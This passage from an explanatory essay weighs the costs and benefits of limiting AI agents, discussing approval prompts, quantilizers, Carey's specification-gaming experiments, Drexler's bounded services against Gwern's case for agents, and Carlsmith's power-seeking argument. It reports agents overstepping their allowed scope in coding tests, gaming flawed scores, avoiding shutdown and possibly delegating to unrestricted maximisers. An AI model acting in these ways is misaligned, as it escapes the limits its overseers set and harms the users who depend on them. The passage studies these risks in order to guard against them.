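Approval steps can still be worth the time they take. In the coding tests by Qu and colleagues, the same model overstepped far less often in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, than in Claude Code. If answering took someone two minutes per run, which is a guess, 100 runs would take 200 minutes and, at the rates they measured, prevent about 27 oversteps. That is about seven and a half minutes per overstep prevented, which is well worth it if the agent might delete the only copy of some login details,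 but not if it would only leave a stray file behind. The products also differ in other ways, so the questions may not explain the whole improvement.

Some limits don't reduce performance. MONA did better than ordinary training on what its designers wanted, and agents with an impact penalty in SafeLife sometimes earned more reward than agents without one. To measure a limit's effect fairly, researchers would give agents the same tasks with and without it, then record how many tasks the agents finish, how much time people spend supervising them and what the whole job costs. Researchers should count only results that the developers wanted, because an agent that cheats can look more productive than one that doesn't.

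### Quantilizers

For most limits, designers can only guess how much safety they get for a given loss of performance. Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper *Quantilizers* describes an agent that lets them calculate this trade-off. MIRI, the AI safety institute where she worked, presents the design in its 2015 announcement *New paper* as a compromise between a human and an expected-utility maximiser.

The agent needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under ordinary behaviour, such as that of a person doing the same job. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 the agent imitates ordinary behaviour, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions that ordinary behaviour might include.

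The actions that remain had a total probability of q. Their probabilities must now add up to 1, so each action becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and all other actions have a probability of 0. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If harm can't be negative, this guarantees that the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the best 1% of plans, and its expected harm is at most 100 times that of ordinary behaviour. Suppose one in a million of the plans people would try for making paperclips burns down the workshop, a loss of 1,000 points. Ordinary behaviour then has an expected harm of 0.001 points. In the worst case, the plan that causes the fire is in the top 1%, so the quantilizer chooses it with a probability of 1 in 10,000, for an expected harm of 0.1 points. A maximiser would choose that plan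 every time if it scored best, and lose all 1,000 points.

If the plans' scores, which leave out the fire, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best fraction q of plans has an average score of 1 − q/2. Subtracting the largest possible expected harm from this average gives the performance the designers can count on.

| q | Average score | Largest expected harm | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
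| 1 (imitation) | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.010 | 0.940 |
| 0.045 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.955 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 0.895 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1.000 | about 0 |
| Maximiser | 1.000 | 1,000 | −999 |

The 0.01-quantilizer gives up only half a percent of the maximiser's score in this example, because no plan is much better than the rest. If one plan in 100,000 scored 100, say by inventing a better bending machine, a maximiser would always choose it. The quantilizer would choose it about once in a thousand tries and average only about 1.1. It is just as likely to choose a disastrous plan as a brilliant one if both are equally rare and score equally well.

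*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model's predictions of human behaviour as the base distribution, and concludes that developers could probably gain more by training a bigger model for longer. Choosing from the best 1% of plans is roughly like drawing 100 and keeping the best, which amounts to fewer than seven successive halvings of the options. Each further halving doubles the harm the guarantee allows. Asking the model to imitate exceptionally capable people would produce better plans, but it would also draw on a riskier class of actions and might lead the model to imitate a deceptive agent.

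### When the guarantee holds

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) divides what designers want into the score they wrote down and a remainder they left out. If the remainder can contain huge losses but only limited gains, no strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If both can be huge, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If the losses are limited, the best guarantee comes from either maximising or imitating.

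Carey also shows why it isn't enough to reward an agent for resembling people as well as for its score. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of the two may settle on a single action. If people almost never take that action, the amount of harm they ordinarily do puts almost no limit on the harm the action could do.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score:

- a car had to leave a valley quickly, but its score rewarded being far to the right
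- a one-legged robot had to travel forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward
- a pinball player was supposed to earn points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but its score didn't penalise trapping.

Agents trained to maximise the flawed score did so by gaming it, and the quantilizers did better than those agents on the true goal in all three tasks. However, the quantilizers didn't reliably beat simple imitation. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer did much better than imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and at pinball, which was the only task in which the theory guaranteed anything.

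Part of the problem may be a shortage of examples. Carey's quantilizers learned by imitating the best human attempts, so a small q excluded most of the data. For hopping, the best 1% of 3,835 attempts is only about 38.

The guarantee also depends on ordinary behaviour being safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers whose base distribution makes every option equally likely. With random goals and a choice between shutdown and 99 rooms, such an agent shuts down only 1% of the time on average, whatever the value of q, just as a maximiser does. The protection therefore comes from basing the choice on what people would do, not from the randomness itself.

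### Many steps

According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor of 1/q can multiply from step to step. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and a person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking each, or one in a billion of taking all three. An agent that applies q = 0.01 separately at every step could take each action with a probability of 1 in 10, so the chance of disaster could rise to 1 in 1,000, a million times the person's.

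The designers could instead apply q = 0.01 only once, to whole plans for the task. The chance of the three-step disaster would then be at most one in ten million, but the agent would have much less freedom to improve on ordinary behaviour. If it spread its selection evenly over 100 steps, it could rule out only about the worst 4.5% of actions at each step, since 0.955¹⁰⁰ is about 0.01. As with episodes, selecting more often improves the work but weakens the guarantee, unless people check what has happened and undo any damage between steps.

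*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a related method for agents whose reward is sometimes wrong. If 100 states appear to be worth at least 0.9 and four of them are really worth nothing, an agent that chooses one at random can expect at least 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864. A maximiser might settle in one of the four and get nothing. But an agent that chooses states at random may spend most of its time travelling between them, so the paper also has agents choose at random between whole policies. It speculates that in one example, an agent could choose from a large range of winning policies by giving up only about 20% of its apparent reward.

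### Would a quantilizer build a maximiser?

A satisficer might build a maximiser because that is an acceptable way to meet its standard. For quantilizers, MIRI argues that building a maximiser is bizarre, so it should have a low probability in the base distribution. If a person bending wire has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of building one, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance.

This answer works for a wire-bender but much less well for a programmer, because people who write software routinely launch optimisation programs, and some now hand their work to AI agents. If one programmer in twenty would solve a problem this way, the bound on the probability that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does the same is 0.05/0.01 = 5, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. A quantilizer that imitates people who delegate freely might well delegate to a maximiser, and the bound on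 its own choices doesn't restrict what the maximiser does next.

### Does useful work come in bounded pieces?

We would lose little by limiting an AI's scope if most valuable work consisted of small tasks anyway. Drexler (2019) describes such a future in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expects a growing collection of AI services that each perform particular tasks, rather than one agent that can do everything. One service would develop new ones, so the whole collection could become as capable as a general agent without any part of it needing large goals.

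Drexler's example of a safe service is translation. A translator can benefit from broad knowledge of the world, but its task is still only to translate. Drexler argues that broad abilities are best built by combining focused ones, and that optimising a system strongly for one task restricts what else it can do. He also thinks human oversight of design work adds value instead of hindering it. In basic AI research, people could guide and monitor the process from outside its main loop, so fast progress wouldn't require them to give up control.

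Gwern argues that tool AIs, which only provide information for people to act on, will lose to agents that act for themselves. His first argument is about speed. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the AI can make the system more than twice as fast. The 100-hour task with ten one-hour reviews shows how the problem grows:

| Speed of the agent | Hours of work | Hours of review | Total | Overhead |
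|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | 10 | 110 | 10% |
| 10 times faster | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100% |
| 100 times faster | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1,000% |

The reviews take no longer than before, but a rival that skips them now finishes in one hour instead of eleven. A limit that seems to slow today's agents only slightly may put them at a large disadvantage as they improve, unless reviewing gets faster too. Other AIs could help speed up the reviews, but people would then have to trust those AIs.

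Gwern also thinks that people eventually stop adding much to the work. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play together, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes, sometimes just a misplaced click, increasingly decided games. People also usually want advice only as a means to a result, as when a driver with directions from Google Maps would rather be at the destination already.

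Gwern's second argument is that acting makes an AI more intelligent, because an agent can choose which examples to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. He notes that experiments designed this way can sometimes do 50% better than ones that divide their effort evenly. He adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

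This last step is weaker than it looks, because an agent can do better by its own score and still do worse by its users' standards. Many of Gwern's examples involve choices inside the computer, such as which part of an image to examine. An agent can make those choices freely without having access to a bank account or the corridor outside. His argument about learning is therefore a good reason not to restrict how an AI thinks, but a much weaker reason to let it act without restriction in the world.

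Drexler's view fits design work, because an engineer can inspect a plan for a bridge before anyone builds it, and a few days' delay matters little. Gwern's view fits trading and warfare, where a slow answer can be worthless. Drexler himself separates basic research from applications that act on the world, which he says raise different concerns. How much is lost by bounding a task therefore depends mainly on how quickly someone has to act and how hard it is to check the result.

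A bounded service might also recommend its own expansion. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan that uses only its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the most effective, so the best plan could be to let it act as an agent. The owner can refuse, but would then give up whatever that plan would have produced.

### The pressure to loosen limits

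AI developers are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues from six premises that AI could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand how power works. He examines three sources of this pressure: such systems may be more useful, the available techniques may favour building them, and planning and awareness may emerge as byproducts of making a system more sophisticated. The third would make scope harder to restrict, because developers could end up with a less limited system without choosing one.

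Carlsmith's next premise is that it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. Someone comparing two products can easily see that one is faster, but its price doesn't reflect its hidden danger. In 2021, Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. He describes these estimates as rough and subjective.

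Carlsmith also lists externalities and competition among the factors that affect whether people deploy dangerous systems. An externality is a harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. Suppose removing its agents' limits would gain a company $10 million but carry a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, ten times the gain. But if the company has only $500 million to lose, its own expected loss is $5 million, so it can still expect to profit by removing the limits.

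Competition makes the overhead of restrictions matter more when an early advantage compounds. Suppose each company's output doubles every four months if nothing slows it down. A 10% overhead stretches that to 4.4 months, and after two years an unrestricted rival would be producing almost one and a half times as much. With a 100% overhead, the rival would be producing eight times as much. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one abandons its limits. If ten companies each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 65%.

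Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, though he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them. Customers may also prefer a slower agent to one that might erase their database. Drexler doubts that competition gives people much reason to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, but he concedes that competition may favour systems that give perversely appealing advice.

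If the same limits applied to every competitor, the paperclip company would keep its customers and pay only the $475 a month. Each competitor would then gain the most by being the only one to break the limits.
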